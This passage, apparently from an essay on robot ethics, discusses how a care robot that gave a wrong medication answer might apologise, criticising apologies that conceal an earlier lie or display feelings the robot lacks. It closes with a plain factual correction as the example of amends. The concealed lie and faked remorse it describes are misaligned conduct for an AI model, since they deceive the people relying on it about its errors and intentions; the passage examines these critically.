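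A company that chose its robot's apologies by how much trust they restored would therefore choose the one that hid the lie. The emotional apology has a different fault, because it expresses feelings that the robot doesn't have. People also judge each other by appearances, as Coeckelbergh says, but a person's guilty face is normally some evidence of guilt, and people resent learning that someone has faked one. A robot's lowered head shows only that its designer programmed the gesture. The learner may still take it as a sign that the robot cares about her and will try harder.

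The robot can make amends without any of this. It could say, "Yesterday I told you that Tuesday's box was right, but it was wrong. Please take out the white tablet, and call your pharmacist if you have already swallowed one."
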